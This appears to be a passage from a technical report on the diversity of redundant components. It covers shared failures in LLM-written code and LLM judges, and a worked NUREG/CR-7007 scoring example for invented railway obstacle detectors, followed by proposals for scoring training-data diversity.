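Changing the agent or the language only modestly reduced the share of program pairs with identical failures. Among programs that failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent had identical failures, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents. The share was 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. Changing the agent usually meant changing the vendor and model too.

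Most of the programs that failed contained the same geometric error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 is large enough. A program with this error can therefore wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

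Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguity about angles explains some failures in other conditions, but the circle mistake is an ordinary error in geometry. The models may have picked it up from similar training text, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible influence. It could also be a natural mistake, since the 1986 students shared errors in geometry without having any such text in common.

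Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, so redundancy still helped. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one bad program. Without that program, the mean for single programs would have been about 173.

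Voting can't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs make it. About a quarter of the possible groups of three contain at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures. Acceptance testing is unlikely to remove such programs, because a program that fails 419 tests in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

An engineer might have done better by choosing one good agent. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed any test. But this was a single task, and the engineer would not have known in advance which agent would do best.

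### How much voting gains from different models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) examined many more tasks, asking 12 language models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

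To measure shared failures, they compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. Suppose two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests. By chance, they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7, or 3. A score of 0 means the overlap equals the average expected by chance.

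The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. The calculation assumes that all tests in a category are equally hard, so part of the excess arises because some tests are harder for every program. The shared failures still matter for a system that relies on redundancy.

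Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much of the theoretical benefit a majority vote achieved. Suppose single programs are fully correct on 88% of problems, and a vote among independent programs would raise this to 95%. If the actual vote reaches 91%, it gains 3 of the possible 7 percentage points, a share of 0.43. The table gives this share for votes among three programs, by whether the programs shared a model, language or type of prompt.

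| What varies | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Type of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model mattered most, but even then the vote achieved less than half of the possible gain on average. Using five programs instead of three hardly changed this. Some pairs of models did better, such as GPT-OSS with Gemini-2.0-flash, which achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. However, the most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. These percentages exclude programs that had failed the basic tests.

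In this experiment, the stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, which seems to contradict Kim and Goel. The difference may come from the task. Many of the weaker models' programs failed for the same simple reasons, such as using a method too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided these mistakes. In a multiple-choice test, models can agree on a wrong answer because it is the most plausible. Nogueira and colleagues also did not test the largest models then available.

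They examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that counting shared test failures can understate the programs' similarity. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these patterns came from the same mistake of using the overall size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Two programs that share such a fault may fail different tests during development and then fail together on an input that nobody tried.

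### One AI assistant in two companies

These results matter even when the finished product contains no language model. Preckshot noted that different management teams sometimes share designers. An AI assistant that writes code for two companies is in effect a shared designer, though not one listed on either organisation chart, even if the companies have different managers and programmers.

Nogueira's figures give a rough estimate of how much sharing a model reduces the benefit of voting. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 when the programs came from at least two models, a loss of about 40%. The loss may be smaller if programmers check and rewrite the assistant's code.

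In a learned channel, even a small piece of shared code can affect what both networks learn. Suppose an assistant writes a program that prepares labelled images for training, and the program drops the label of any person partly outside the picture. If both companies use such a program, both networks will learn to ignore people at the edge of the image, even if the companies collected and labelled their images separately.

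Tests written by the same assistant may not reveal the mistake, because an assistant that confuses the two kinds of circle can write a faulty program and then a test that accepts the faulty answer. To guard against this, Nogueira and colleagues did not evaluate GPT-5-mini, which they used to generate test inputs, and they took the correct outputs from programs that people had written.

Using a different assistant as a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.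 Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because the judges accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

To find out whether two companies share an assistant, an engineer needs to know which model and version wrote or labelled each part, since products with different names can run the same model. Giving the assistant different instructions at each company is unlikely to solve the problem, because varying the prompt raised the benefit of voting only from 0.41 to 0.44.

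## Scoring two obstacle detectors: a worked example

This example applies the NRC's NUREG/CR-7007 worksheet, with its published weights, to a driverless freight train. The train, its detectors and all the failure counts are invented, but the layout follows a real proposal. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes a detector with two channels and a voter. The voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If both report one but at different distances, it uses the shorter. It also signals a fault if the channels disagree for long. The paper recommends that one channel use conventional image processing without AI, but accepts two differently trained neural networks. Either way, engineers must run a statistical test to show that the channels fail independently.

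### Three designs

In Case 1, two companies each supply a neural network to detect obstacles. The first is a convolutional network and the second is a transformer. They run on chips of different designs from different makers, under different operating systems, but both companies use the same programming language. Each channel has its own camera of the same type. Both companies bought the same set of labelled railway recordings and trained their networks on it.

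Case 2 changes only the second channel. Its network now detects clear track instead of obstacles, and it uses stereo depth from a pair of cameras as well as the ordinary image. Both networks still learn from the same recordings and labels.

In Case 3, one company trains the same network code twice and runs both networks on identical computers with similar cameras. Separate teams collect and label the two sets of training data, each following instructions it wrote itself. Separate teams also test the two channels.

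For each attribute, the table gives the sum of the criterion weights, followed by the points, which are that sum multiplied by the attribute weight and by 100. Case 1 appears twice because its score depends on how the analyst classifies the two networks.

| Attribute (weight) | Case 1 as "different approaches" | Case 1 as "different architectures" | Case 2 as "different approaches" | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
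| Design (1.000) | 0.500: 50.0 | 0.167: 16.7 | 0.500: 50.0 | 0 |
| Manufacturer (0.250) | 0.400: 10.0 | 0.400: 10.0 | 0.400: 10.0 | 0 |
| Logic processing (0.644) | 0.700: 45.1 | 0.700: 45.1 | 0.700: 45.1 | 0 |
| Functional (0.600) | 0 | 0 | 0.333: 20.0 | 0 |
| Human (0.683) | 0.700: 47.8 | 0.700: 47.8 | 0.700: 47.8 | 0.100: 6.8 |
| Signal (0.867) | 0.167: 14.5 | 0.167: 14.5 | 0.500: 43.3 | 0.167: 14.5 |
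| Software (0.733) | 1.000: 73.3 | 0.600: 44.0 | 1.000: 73.3 | 0 |
| Total | 241 | 178 | 290 | 21 |
| Normalised score | 0.89 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 0.08 |

Only Case 2 reaches the threshold of 1.0.

### How the classification changes the score

An analyst who accepts the networks in Case 1 as "different approaches within a technology" has to tick only two boxes, one for the approaches and one for the separate cameras. The worksheet fills in the rest as inherent credit. An analyst who considers them only "different architectures" has to tick six boxes, for the architectures, chip makers, companies, cameras, algorithms and operating systems. The worksheet still adds some inherent credit, such as 45 points for logic processing when the analyst ticks different makers of different designs.

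The second analyst does more work and gets a score 63 points lower. About 33 of those points come from the design criterion itself. The other 29 are inherent credit for different timing and different programming languages, even though the companies use the same language.

The training data have no effect on either score. Case 1 would still score 241 or 178 if the second company had collected and labelled its own recordings, or if both companies had started from the same pretrained model.

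Gleirscher and colleagues would prefer to replace the transformer with conventional image processing, which would prevent the two channels from sharing learned mistakes. But the score would stay at 241, because "different approaches" already earns every point for software. If the analyst accepted the hand-written program as a different technology, the score would rise only to 257, or 0.95, and the pair would still fail.

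### How Case 2 passes

Case 2 gets 20 points for giving the second network a different task and 29 for stereo depth, which measures a different quantity from the ordinary image by the same physical effect. It needs both differences to pass, because the pair would score 0.96 with only the new task and 0.99 with only stereo depth.

These changes could reduce joint failures, but they would earn the same points even if they didn't, for example because the labels had taught both networks to ignore the same obstacles.

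Whether Case 2 passes also depends on how the networks are classified. If they count only as different architectures, and the analyst again claims the other differences one by one, Case 2 scores 227, or 0.84.

### Why Case 3 scores so little

Case 3 earns 14.5 points for separate cameras and 6.8 for separate test teams. The company may have spent most of its money on the separate recordings and labels, but these earn no points because the worksheet has no row for data.

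A generous analyst could fit the data into other rows. Counting the labelling teams as different designers would add 14 points, and putting separate managers in charge of them would add 20. The analyst might also argue that different weights make the networks different algorithms, which would add another 29. All three changes would raise the score to 85, or 0.31, still far below the threshold.

The main text of NUREG/CR-7007 sorts designs into groups by how much their technology differs and describes acceptable combinations of criteria for three of them. Case 3 belongs to a fourth group, in which both systems have the same basic components, and NUREG/CR-7007 sets no standard combination for it. One example from this group is ELEKTRA, an Austrian system that prevents conflicting train movements and runs different applications on a common platform. For such designs, an applicant must show from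 other evidence, such as operating experience and quality control, that the shared platform is not a credible source of common failure.

### When the passing pair fails more often

Suppose the annotators of the shared recordings had instructions to mark only objects between the rails. The rails are about 1.4 metres apart, but a freight wagon is about 3 metres wide, so it can hit someone sitting just outside them. Scenes containing such a person would be labelled as having no obstacle and a clear track. Both networks in Case 2 would therefore learn to ignore people beside the rails, despite their different tasks and the second network's use of stereo depth.

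In Case 3, the first labelling team made the same mistake, but the second team marked everything in the train's path. The next table gives invented results for 10,000 test scenes, each with one obstacle.

| Position of obstacle | Scenes | Case 2: missed by first / second | Case 2: missed by both | Case 3: missed by first / second | Case 3: missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the rails | 9,900 | 99 / 99 | 10 | 99 / 99 | 60 |
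| Beside the rails but in the train's path | 100 | 90 / 90 | 85 | 90 / 10 | 9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 189 / 189 | 95 | 189 / 109 | 69 |

Case 2 passes with 1.07 and misses 95 obstacles on both channels. Case 3 fails with 0.08 and misses 69.

Case 2 has the better counts for obstacles between the rails. Its failures there have a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.60 for Case 3. The 0.60 comes from Gottschalk and colleagues, who found correlations close to that on small image collections even when networks differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. Separate data alone may therefore achieve less than the company hopes. Case 3 still does better overall because one labelling mistake accounts for 85 of the 95 joint misses in Case 2.

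Different assumptions can reverse the result:

- If fewer than about 66 of the 10,000 obstacles were beside the rails, Case 2 would have fewer joint misses.
- Case 2 would also do better if the correlation in Case 3 were above about 0.87 for obstacles between the rails. This is conceivable, since both networks have the same architecture.
- If the second labelling team had made the same mistake as the first, Case 3 would have about 145 joint misses.

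The example therefore shows only that a pair of detectors that meets the diversity criteria can fail together more often than a pair that doesn't. It does not show how often this happens with real detectors.

Neither pair would necessarily be safe enough. Gleirscher and colleagues use a limit of one missed obstacle per ten million hours for a freight train. Suppose the train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. The pair in Case 2 misses 0.95% of obstacles, or about 9.5 per ten million hours, and the pair in Case 3 misses about 7. But an engineer who assumed that the channels in Case 2 failed independently would calculate a miss rate of 0.0189 × 0.0189, or 0.036%, which is about 0.36 missed obstacles per ten million hours and within the limit. Their proposal reaches the limit by combining three two-channel detectors, which also have to be independent of one another.

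### What a careful reviewer can remove

NUREG/CR-7007 tells reviewers to confirm inherent credit by looking for common parts, design methods and staff. If the application doesn't explain how the technologies differ, reviewers may need to ask for more information.

Applied to Case 2, these checks quickly bring the score below the threshold. The table shows the effect of four successive changes.

| Reviewer's decision | Points removed | Score left | Normalised score |
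|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the worksheet as submitted | 0 | 290 | 1.07 |
| Remove credit for different timing | 22 | 268 | 0.99 |
| Remove credit for different languages | 7 | 260 | 0.96 |
| Count the networks as different architectures | 33 | 227 | 0.84 |
| Keep only credit relevant to both networks misreading a usable image | 132 | 95 | 0.35 |

The language credit is wrong because both companies use the same language. The timing credit is more debatable. The networks perform their calculations in a different order, but both process each image as it arrives, and the order has little effect on what they have learned to recognise. Removing the timing credit alone is enough to make the pair fail.

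A precedent in the nuclear text supports the third change. Engineers can configure a programmable logic chip to imitate an ordinary processor and run the same software. The two chips are still physically different, but the text advises treating them as different architectures, because much of the expected difference in logic has disappeared. Two networks trained on the same labels are a less extreme case because they don't run the same program, but training still pushes both towards the same answers, including any wrong ones. The text also repeats an NRC warning against assuming diversity from "name-plate" differences, which would apply to an argument based only on the words "convolutional" and "transformer".

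The last change follows from the rule that the chosen attributes should address the postulated failure. Gleirscher and colleagues distinguish simultaneous sensor failures from simultaneous failures of the software that interprets the sensor data. For the software failures, a reviewer might keep only the 95 points for architecture, algorithms, task and stereo depth, because different chips, operating systems and companies, and a second camera of the same type, would not help either network recognise an obstacle in a clear image.

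However, the reviewer can't meaningfully compare 95 with the usual threshold, because the threshold comes from designs that earned points for every kind of protection, including protection against faulty chips. The relevance rule gives the reviewer a good reason to question the total, but it doesn't provide a new pass mark.

The reviewer can also compare Case 2 with the standard combination for different architectures, which calls for all three signal criteria as far as practical. Case 2 lacks the highest-ranked one, different quantities measured by different physical effects. A radar or LiDAR could supply it, so the reviewer could ask for another sensor without relying on the score. That may be safer, because the standard combination scores only 266, or 0.98, under the worksheet's weights. A design that followed it exactly would be acceptable under the main text but fall just short of the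 threshold in the appendix.

### What the checks can't correct

A radar in the second channel would add 43 points to the reclassified Case 2, raising it from 227 to 270, a normalised score of 1.00 after rounding. But if engineers trained the radar network on the same labels, it could also learn to ignore people beside the rails. The pair would then be back at the threshold even though both channels shared the same labelling mistake.

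The checks can remove unjustified points from Case 2, but they can't add any to Case 3 for its separate data. The company could ask the reviewer to consider its design as an alternative to the standard combinations. NUREG/CR-7007 allows this if the differences have a comparable effect on the sources, locations and triggers of common failures. Separate labels address a source of failure, so the company could at least make this argument. It would have to do so outside the worksheet and explain why a fault in the identical computers or code would not disable both channels.

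### Records to request

A reviewer needs records both to check the points in the worksheet and to find the shared causes that it leaves out.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Network designs, training code and starting weights | Whether the networks share a pretrained model, or one learned by imitating the other |
| Chips, circuit boards, drivers, compilers and mathematical libraries | Whether the equipment and software credits reflect real differences |
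| Staff and contractors for design, labelling, installation and testing | Whether the same people worked on both channels |
| Camera models, positions, calibration and cleaning arrangements | Whether dirt, glare or a maintenance error could affect both channels |
| Sources, routes, dates and file hashes of the training recordings | Whether the networks learned from the same scenes or have the same gaps |
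| Every version of the labelling instructions, with answers to annotators' questions | Whether both networks learned the same mistaken definition of an obstacle |
| Models used to generate images or suggest labels | Whether both sets of training data contain one model's mistakes |
| Results for each channel on every test scene, with software versions | How often the current versions fail together, and on which obstacles |

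The test labels need an independent check too. If the engineers labelled the test scenes using the instructions that covered only objects between the rails, they would count 10 joint misses for Case 2 and 60 for Case 3. The results would leave out the 85 people whom both channels missed in Case 2. In Case 3, the second network correctly detected 90 people beside the rails, but the engineers would record these detections as false alarms and might then retrain the network to ignore those people.

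Whoever relabels the scenes should work from a description of the space the train occupies, not from the original instructions. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling an image takes 5 to 90 minutes and costs about €0.78 to €22.50 at German wages. At those rates, relabelling all 10,000 scenes would cost about €8,000 to €225,000. The reviewer could start with the scenes in which the two channels disagree, but should also include some in which both report a clear track, because both may have missed the same obstacle.

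## Adapting the framework to learned components

In the railway example, the pair of detectors that passed missed more obstacles than the pair that failed, mainly because the worksheet has no row for training data. Adding one would not be enough, because a designer could still make up for shared labels with points from other rows, and the weights would still reflect what engineers have used rather than what works. Fixing these problems takes larger changes, and it may be better to drop the total score.

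### A row for training data

Several proposals for redundant machine learning already count data as a kind of diversity. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) lists five ways learned components can differ: training data, model type, software framework, input sensors and hardware. It also treats training data as part of the specification, because a written definition can miss cases. A dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, for example, would leave out someone in a wheelchair.

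Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, recommend that redundant components in vehicles and machinery have either different inputs and functions, or different models, training data and development teams. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, want redundant models to differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware, training data and vendor. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend different training sets. They cite NUREG/CR-7007 as a source on diversity but don't use its score.

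None of these works ranks the differences, and Delseny and colleagues list how to assess dissimilarity as an open question. A data row therefore needs a new ranking, and the one proposed below is untested. The highest ranks go to the kinds of sharing that let one mistake affect many training examples and that are hard to notice in tests. The weights follow the NUREG/CR-7007 rule for an attribute with four criteria.

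| Proposed criterion | Weight | Reason for its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling instructions written independently | 0.4 | A wrong definition affects every example of that kind, and often the test labels too |
| No common pretrained model, and no common model that supplied images or labels | 0.3 | Both networks can inherit its weaknesses, even if their other data differ |
| Recordings from different collectors, places and seasons | 0.2 | Every collection has gaps, but engineers can fill those they find |
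| Different annotators and labelling software | 0.1 | Individual slips tend to be scattered |

A channel with no learned parts can't share any of these origins, so it would get full credit. This would correct an oddity in the worksheet, which gave no extra points for replacing one of two neural networks with conventional image processing.

The attribute also needs a weight, which the nuclear formula would set to zero because none of the reference designs used different training data. Suppose engineers choose 1.000 instead, the same weight as design diversity. The reference designs have no learned parts, so each should get all 100 points for data, which raises the divisor from 271 to 371. The table applies the new row to the railway designs, on the assumption that the two networks in Case 2 share a pretrained model and that neither network in Case 3 uses one.

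| Pair | Points in existing rows | Points for data | New normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: different tasks, same recordings and labels | 290 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Case 2 with entirely separate data | 290 | 100 | 1.05 |
| Case 2 with radar, separate recordings and no common pretrained model, but the same labelling instructions | 333 | 50 | 1.03 |
| Case 3: same code and computers, separate data | 21 | 100 | 0.33 |

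The original Case 2 now fails unless the company pays for separate data. If the analyst gave the reference designs no points for data, the divisor would stay at 271 and the original Case 2 would still pass.

The new row can be expensive to satisfy. A second set of labels for 100,000 images would cost between €78,000 and €2.25 million at the rates Gottschalk and colleagues estimated. The designer also needs records from suppliers, who may not want to reveal where their images or pretrained models came from.

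The third pair in the table shows that adding a row isn't enough. The pair passes because its points for radar and separate recordings make up for the shared instructions, even if those instructions leave out people beside the rails.

### Minimum requirements

A minimum requirement would prevent this. For each shared cause of failure the analyst postulates, the designer would have to show at least one difference that protects against it, and points for other differences couldn't make up for a missing one. Two learned channels might need separately written labelling instructions, unrelated pretrained models, different sensors and different processors. NUREG/CR-7007 already tells designers to choose attributes that address the postulated failures, and the minimum would make that instruction binding whatever the total score.

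Voting systems need such a rule too. deVadoss and Artzt borrow a result from distributed computing that a system of 3f + 1 modules can reach the right decision even if f of them behave arbitrarily, so four modules can tolerate one faulty module. But if two of the four were trained on the same bad labels, both may be wrong at once, which is more faults than the guarantee covers.

In one of their examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person, so the car follows the majority and drives on. This is the right decision if the fifth module has made an isolated mistake, but if the other four share a labelling error, they outvote the only module that is right.

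Morikawa and Matsubara's proposal has a similar weakness. The car safety standard ISO 26262 generally treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe to ignore. The proposal would extend this to wrong outputs from three or more learned components, provided that the components work independently. In the earlier example with easy and hard scenes, each network missed 1.09% of obstacles, so three independent networks would all miss the same obstacle about 1.3 times in a million. If the same scenes were hard for all three networks, they would all miss it about 100 times in a million, or 77 times as often.

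Minimum requirements can make a system less safe by forcing engineers to use a worse network. Suppose two networks built on one good pretrained model each miss 1% of obstacles, and the second also misses 30% of the obstacles the first misses. Both miss the same 0.3% of obstacles. Suppose a rule against shared pretrained models then makes the engineers build the second network on a weaker model. If the new network misses 5% of all obstacles, including 40% of those the first misses, the joint rate rises to 0.4%. A regulator could allow an exception if a large test, with independently produced labels, shows that the pair with the shared model is safer.

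Scoring also requires deciding when two pretrained models are different enough. If one is a later version of the other, or was trained to imitate it, a yes-or-no answer hides their similarity. One solution, from Kharchenko, Nikitina and Vilkomir's *Optimal Selection of Diversity Types for Safety-Critical Computer Systems* (2014), is to give each pair of options a diversity value between 0 and 1 and take a weighted sum. Their method then looks for the cheapest pair of designs that reaches a required total.

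Their example covers chips, circuit boards, programming languages and development tools, not machine learning, but their method of recording which choices depend on others would be useful for learned channels. For instance, choosing a manufacturer limits the choice of chip families. Accounting for these dependencies reduces 54,000 conceivable designs to 374 feasible ones. A similar map for neural networks could show that choosing a certain pretrained model also fixes the architecture and most of the training data.

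However, the total still lets high values offset low ones, and experts have to supply all the values. The arithmetic can also go wrong. The published example gives totals of 0.49 and 0.73 for two pairs of designs, but the printed terms add up to 0.42 and 0.38. The second pair, which costs more, therefore looks much more diverse than the first when, by the printed terms, it is slightly less diverse.

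### Weights from measured failures

The strongest objection to the nuclear weights was that frequency of use is weak evidence of effectiveness. With neural networks, engineers could estimate the weights from coincident failures instead. The coding experiment by Ron and colleagues is a rough template for such a study. They varied the agent, model and programming language and ran every program on the same tests. A study of learned channels would instead vary the channels along the nuclear criteria and the proposed data criteria.

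Engineers would start with one standard recipe for a railway obstacle detector and change one thing at a time: the chip it runs on, architecture, training objective, development team, sensor, task, pretrained model, set of recordings or labelling instructions. Training each version 10 times from different random starts would show how much of the difference comes from chance. Pairing the 10 standard networks with the 10 networks of one variant gives 100 pairs, but treating these as 100 independent results would greatly overstate the certainty of the findings, because the pairs contain only 20 separate networks.

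Retraining also can't show how much labelling instructions differ in general. If the study compares only two sets of instructions, it mostly measures whether those two happen to contain the same mistake. Engineers would need several sets, each written by people who hadn't seen the others. Labelling 100,000 images five times would cost about €390,000 to €11 million at the same rates, which would probably be the study's largest expense.

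Two checks would show whether the study detects what it should. Moving a trained network to another chip should hardly change which obstacles it misses. Planting the same labelling mistake in both channels' training data should clearly increase the number of obstacles they both miss, compared with planting it in only one.

The test needs enough joint misses to tell the pairs apart. If two networks miss the same 0.5% of obstacles, 10,000 scenes produce about 50 joint misses, and chance could move that number up or down by 14, so a pair with 40 might be no better. If the engineers choose 10,000 difficult scenes in which both networks miss the same 5%, they get about 500 joint misses and a margin of less than 10%. They should still report results for ordinary scenes separately, because a difference that helps in difficult scenes may not help in ordinary ones.

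They also need changed conditions, such as snow, darkness, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar railway line. Simulation is a cheap way to produce these, but it can miss faults. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart, its low rate of vehicle detection and its failure to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot appeared only in the laboratory, not in their simulator. The simulated LiDAR was so slow that they kept only the 30 degrees directly ahead, and timing varied so much between runs that they couldn't repeat a test exactly. A weight estimated only in a simulator could therefore be badly wrong for real sensors.

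A logistic regression, which estimates how each difference changes the odds of a joint miss, could then supply the weights. For each obstacle that network A missed,

ln(odds that B also misses it) = a + b × (B's overall miss rate) + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Each d is 1 if the networks differ on that criterion and 0 if they don't. A negative w means the difference makes a joint miss less likely.

Suppose two networks built the same way each miss 60% of the obstacles the other misses, which is odds of 1.5. The table shows how two invented weights would affect a pair of networks that each miss 1% of all obstacles.

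| Difference between the networks | Weight | Odds of repeating a miss | Share of misses repeated | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.60% |
| Architecture | −0.4 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50% |
| Labelling instructions | −1.1 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.33% |
| Both | −1.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 0.25% |

Including B's miss rate in the formula separates diversity from accuracy. Engineers should also fit the model without that rate, because a new architecture that makes different mistakes, but many more of them, could still increase joint misses.

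The last row of the table assumes that the two differences work independently. This may be wrong. For example, a new architecture might help only when the data differ too. Changing one thing at a time can't reveal such interactions, so the study would need a second round that tests random combinations of changes.

The results would also test the proposed ranking of the data criteria. If the ranking is right, separate labelling instructions should reduce joint misses the most, followed in order by separate pretrained models, recordings and annotators. If the order changes from task to task, the criteria shouldn't have fixed ranks.

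Such changes in the weights are likely. New labelling instructions help only if the old ones were wrong, so their weight depends partly on how many mistakes the studied instructions contained. A radar channel helps a lot in fog but less in wet snow. The learning methods that Li and colleagues compared were more diverse on photographs than on house prices. Weights may also become outdated as training methods change.

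Engineers can test whether weights carry over to a new task by estimating them on all the tasks but one, predicting joint misses on the one left out, and repeating this for each task. If the predictions are no better than predicting the average for every pair, engineers should not use the weights for a new task. Even a test on a few tasks would be better than any the nuclear score has had, provided that some of the pairs are deliberately poor.

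A company that can measure its own pair of channels doesn't need the weights for its final safety argument. The weights would be most useful at the start of a project, when engineers must choose which two channels to build and have nothing to test yet.

### A score that gives a probability

The nuclear score has no physical meaning, so a normalised score of 1.07 can't be converted into a rate of joint failure. The beta-factor method, which nuclear risk analysts use for common-cause failures, does produce a probability. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the other components. If each of two components fails with probability Q,

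P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q at 1% and β at 0.25, both fail 0.256% of the time, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a digital reactor trip system with four divisions. Each division has two processors that compare sensor readings with trip limits, and all eight processors are identical. Data on shared failures were too scarce to calculate β directly, so Bao and colleagues graded eight defences from A, the worst, to E, the best. Each grade has a number of points, and β is the total points divided by a fixed number. A high total is bad, unlike in NUREG/CR-7007.

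| Defence | Hardware: grade and points | Software: grade and points |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | B+: 212 | A: 23,976 |
| Separation | E: 8 | A+: 10,112 |
| Understanding | A: 1,800 | A: 7,992 |
| Human-machine interface | C: 173 | C: 379 |
| Tests | C: 69 | C: 379 |
| Analysis | D: 25 | D: 45 |
| Control | D: 25 | D: 28 |
| Safety culture | E: 5 | E: 7 |
| Total | 2,317 | 42,918 |
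| Divided by | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| β | 0.045 | 0.429 |

The software figure means that 42.9% of software failures disable all eight processors. Another 56.8% disable both processors in one division, because the divisions can receive different inputs. Only 0.3% affect a single processor, as expected when every processor runs the same program.

Nobody has measured whether software failures are almost ten times as likely to be shared as hardware failures. The hardware points came from an earlier method in which reliability engineers judged the importance of each defence, and even the worst hardware grades give a β of only 0.3. Bao and colleagues thought this too low for identical software. As "a preliminary solution", they changed the points to allow values up to 0.999 and to give more weight to diversity and human interaction.

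Entering the hardware grades in the software table gives a β of 0.107, more than twice the hardware result for the same grades. The rest of the gap between the hardware and software results comes from worse grades for two defences. Raising the redundancy and diversity grade alone from A to C would cut the software β from 0.429 to 0.197.

The probability that a processor's software fails at all, about 0.019%, also came from a model, not from tests. The model traces failures to human errors during development and compares the quality of the development process with that of similar systems. It would need to include new causes of failure, such as gaps in training data, to be used for neural networks.

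Bao and colleagues found that shared software failures barely affected the trip system's calculated failure probability, more than 95% of which came from control rods sticking mechanically. A neural network that misses 1% of obstacles fails more than 50 times as often as one of these processors, so this finding might not hold for learned channels.

The beta factor is still better suited to neural networks than the nuclear score, because engineers can check it against test results. The earlier test of 10,000 scenes, for example, gave a β of about 0.24. Analysts could grade a pair's defences before training, predict β and compare the prediction with the test. The old hardware scale would probably predict too low a β, since its maximum is 0.3 and the ImageNet pairs had failure correlations of 0.37 to 0.77. Correlation isn't quite the same as β, but the two are close when channels are equally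 reliable.

β can also change with conditions. It may be low for a camera and radar in clear weather and high in snow, so engineers would need a separate value for each condition.

### A list without a total

The easiest change is to replace the point total with a written argument like the one Preckshot asked for in 1994. Engineers would keep the attributes, including the new one for data, as its headings. Under each heading, they would name a possible shared cause of failure, explain which difference protects against it, and give evidence that the difference exists and works.

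For labelling errors, for example, the company could provide both sets of instructions, the names of the people who wrote them, and an independent expert's labels for a sample of scenes. It could then report how many obstacles both networks missed in that sample. If the same person wrote both sets of instructions, the reviewer would see the problem under a separate heading for labelling errors, so the use of a second brand of processor would not hide it.

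The NRC wanted something more definite than Preckshot's method because written arguments are hard to prepare and check. Two reviewers may also judge the same argument differently. Minimum requirements would remove some of this uncertainty because companies would know in advance which kinds of sharing are unacceptable.

Until someone carries out a calibration study, a written argument with a few minimum requirements and a measured rate of coincident failures is easier to defend than any total score. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this position when they advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible.

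### What nuclear regulators have said about machine learning

No nuclear regulator appears to have applied the NUREG/CR-7007 score to machine learning. Recent official documents support diversity as a principle but don't explain how to judge it between learned channels.

The fullest statement is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), in which the Canadian, British and American regulators set out principles that are neither requirements nor guidance. They expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful for AI. They also say that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Taken literally, this is too strong, because tests can estimate how often a fixed network fails on a known mix of inputs. But the mix of inputs in a real reactor accident is hard to know in advance.

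The regulators conclude that confidence may have to come from the design of the whole system. They suggest combining AI with the simplest possible technology, so that unknown failures of the AI can't cause harm. They also mention that an AI system installed at several reactors could fail at all of them from a common cause, a danger that a score for one plant would not reflect.

An assessment published in October 2024 examined the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC, it found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported possible gaps in 71 of the guides. His eight categories of gaps include software for critical applications and periodic testing, but not diversity. The recommendations he described include new guidance on data quality,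 tests for rare events and fail-safe design.

The NRC's working group preferred new guidance documents to new regulations. It placed both relying on industry standards and changing nothing among the less desirable options. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an assessment is complete. He recommended early meetings, where an applicant could ask which records of training data the staff would want.

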